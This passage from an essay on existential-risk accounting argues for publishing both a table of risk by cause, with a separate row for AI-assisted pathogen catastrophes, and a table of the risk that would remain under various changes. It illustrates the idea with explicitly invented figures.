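The AI forecasts may be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more danger, but the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold when they assumed that very capable AI would arrive by 2070.

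### Publishing two tables

The Global Burden of Disease study publishes one table of deaths by cause, in which each death appears once, and another by risk factor, in which the same death can count several times. Lung cancer is listed in the first table and smoking in the second, so no one has to choose whether to attribute a smoker's death to the cancer or to smoking.

A risk budget could copy this. The tables below use the revised example, in which some attackers had another weapon or could have managed without AI.

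| By cause | Risk this century |
|---|---|
| AI without an engineered pathogen | 3% |
| AI with an engineered pathogen | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen without AI | 1% |
| Other causes | 2% |
| Total | 10% |

| By change | Risk that would remain |
|---|---|
| No AI | 3.5% |
| No engineered pathogens | 6.2% |
| Neither | 2% |
| DNA suppliers check every customer | 7.5% |

*Invented figures. The last row assumes, as before, that the checks would stop all 250 human attacks that used AI.*

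When a budget has only a few hazards, its cause table can improve on the health version by giving the most important combination its own row. Health statisticians have to choose a single cause for each death because they have thousands of possible combinations. A budget with as many hazards as Ord's would have far too many combinations to list, so it could show the two or three largest and group the rest.

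The cause table can't replace the table of changes. A reader who saw only that AI contributed to 7 points of risk would expect 3 percent to remain without AI. The correct figure is 3.5 percent, because some human attackers would have succeeded anyway. For pathogens, the reader would expect 5 percent, but the correct figure is 6.2 percent.

The table of changes can also include policies, which makes it more useful for spending decisions once someone adds costs. An analyst can add changes without altering the other rows, whereas adding a row to a Shapley calculation can change all the shares. Ord's book already contains part of such a table in its separate estimate for great-power war.

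One objection is that two tables let advocates quote whichever number is larger. An AI safety group would say that AI contributes to 7 points of risk, rather than that removing it would prevent 6.5. A biosecurity agency would claim 5 points for pathogens rather than 3.8, so the two groups together would claim 12 points out of a total of 10.

A single table doesn't prevent this, because the two groups would then argue over the filing rule. The AI safety group would ask for joint catastrophes to go under AI, and the biosecurity agency would ask for them to go under pathogens. AI's published figure could then be anywhere from 3 to 7 percent, and a reader couldn't see how much of it depended on that choice. If the overlap has its own row, anyone can check that both groups are counting the same 4 percentage points.

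The wording of the table of changes also makes exaggeration harder. "Without AI, the risk would be 3.5 percent instead of 10" includes the comparison and the remaining risk, which "AI is responsible for 65 percent of existential risk" omits. A budget's publishers should print the remaining risks and leave out the percentage shares.

Some readers will still add up percentages that overlap. Doll and Peto could only hope that nobody would do this with their cancer percentages, and a warning in a footnote would probably work little better for AI. The main table therefore has to show the overlap. A newspaper with space for only one table should print the one by cause, since it includes the joint catastrophes and still adds up to the real total.
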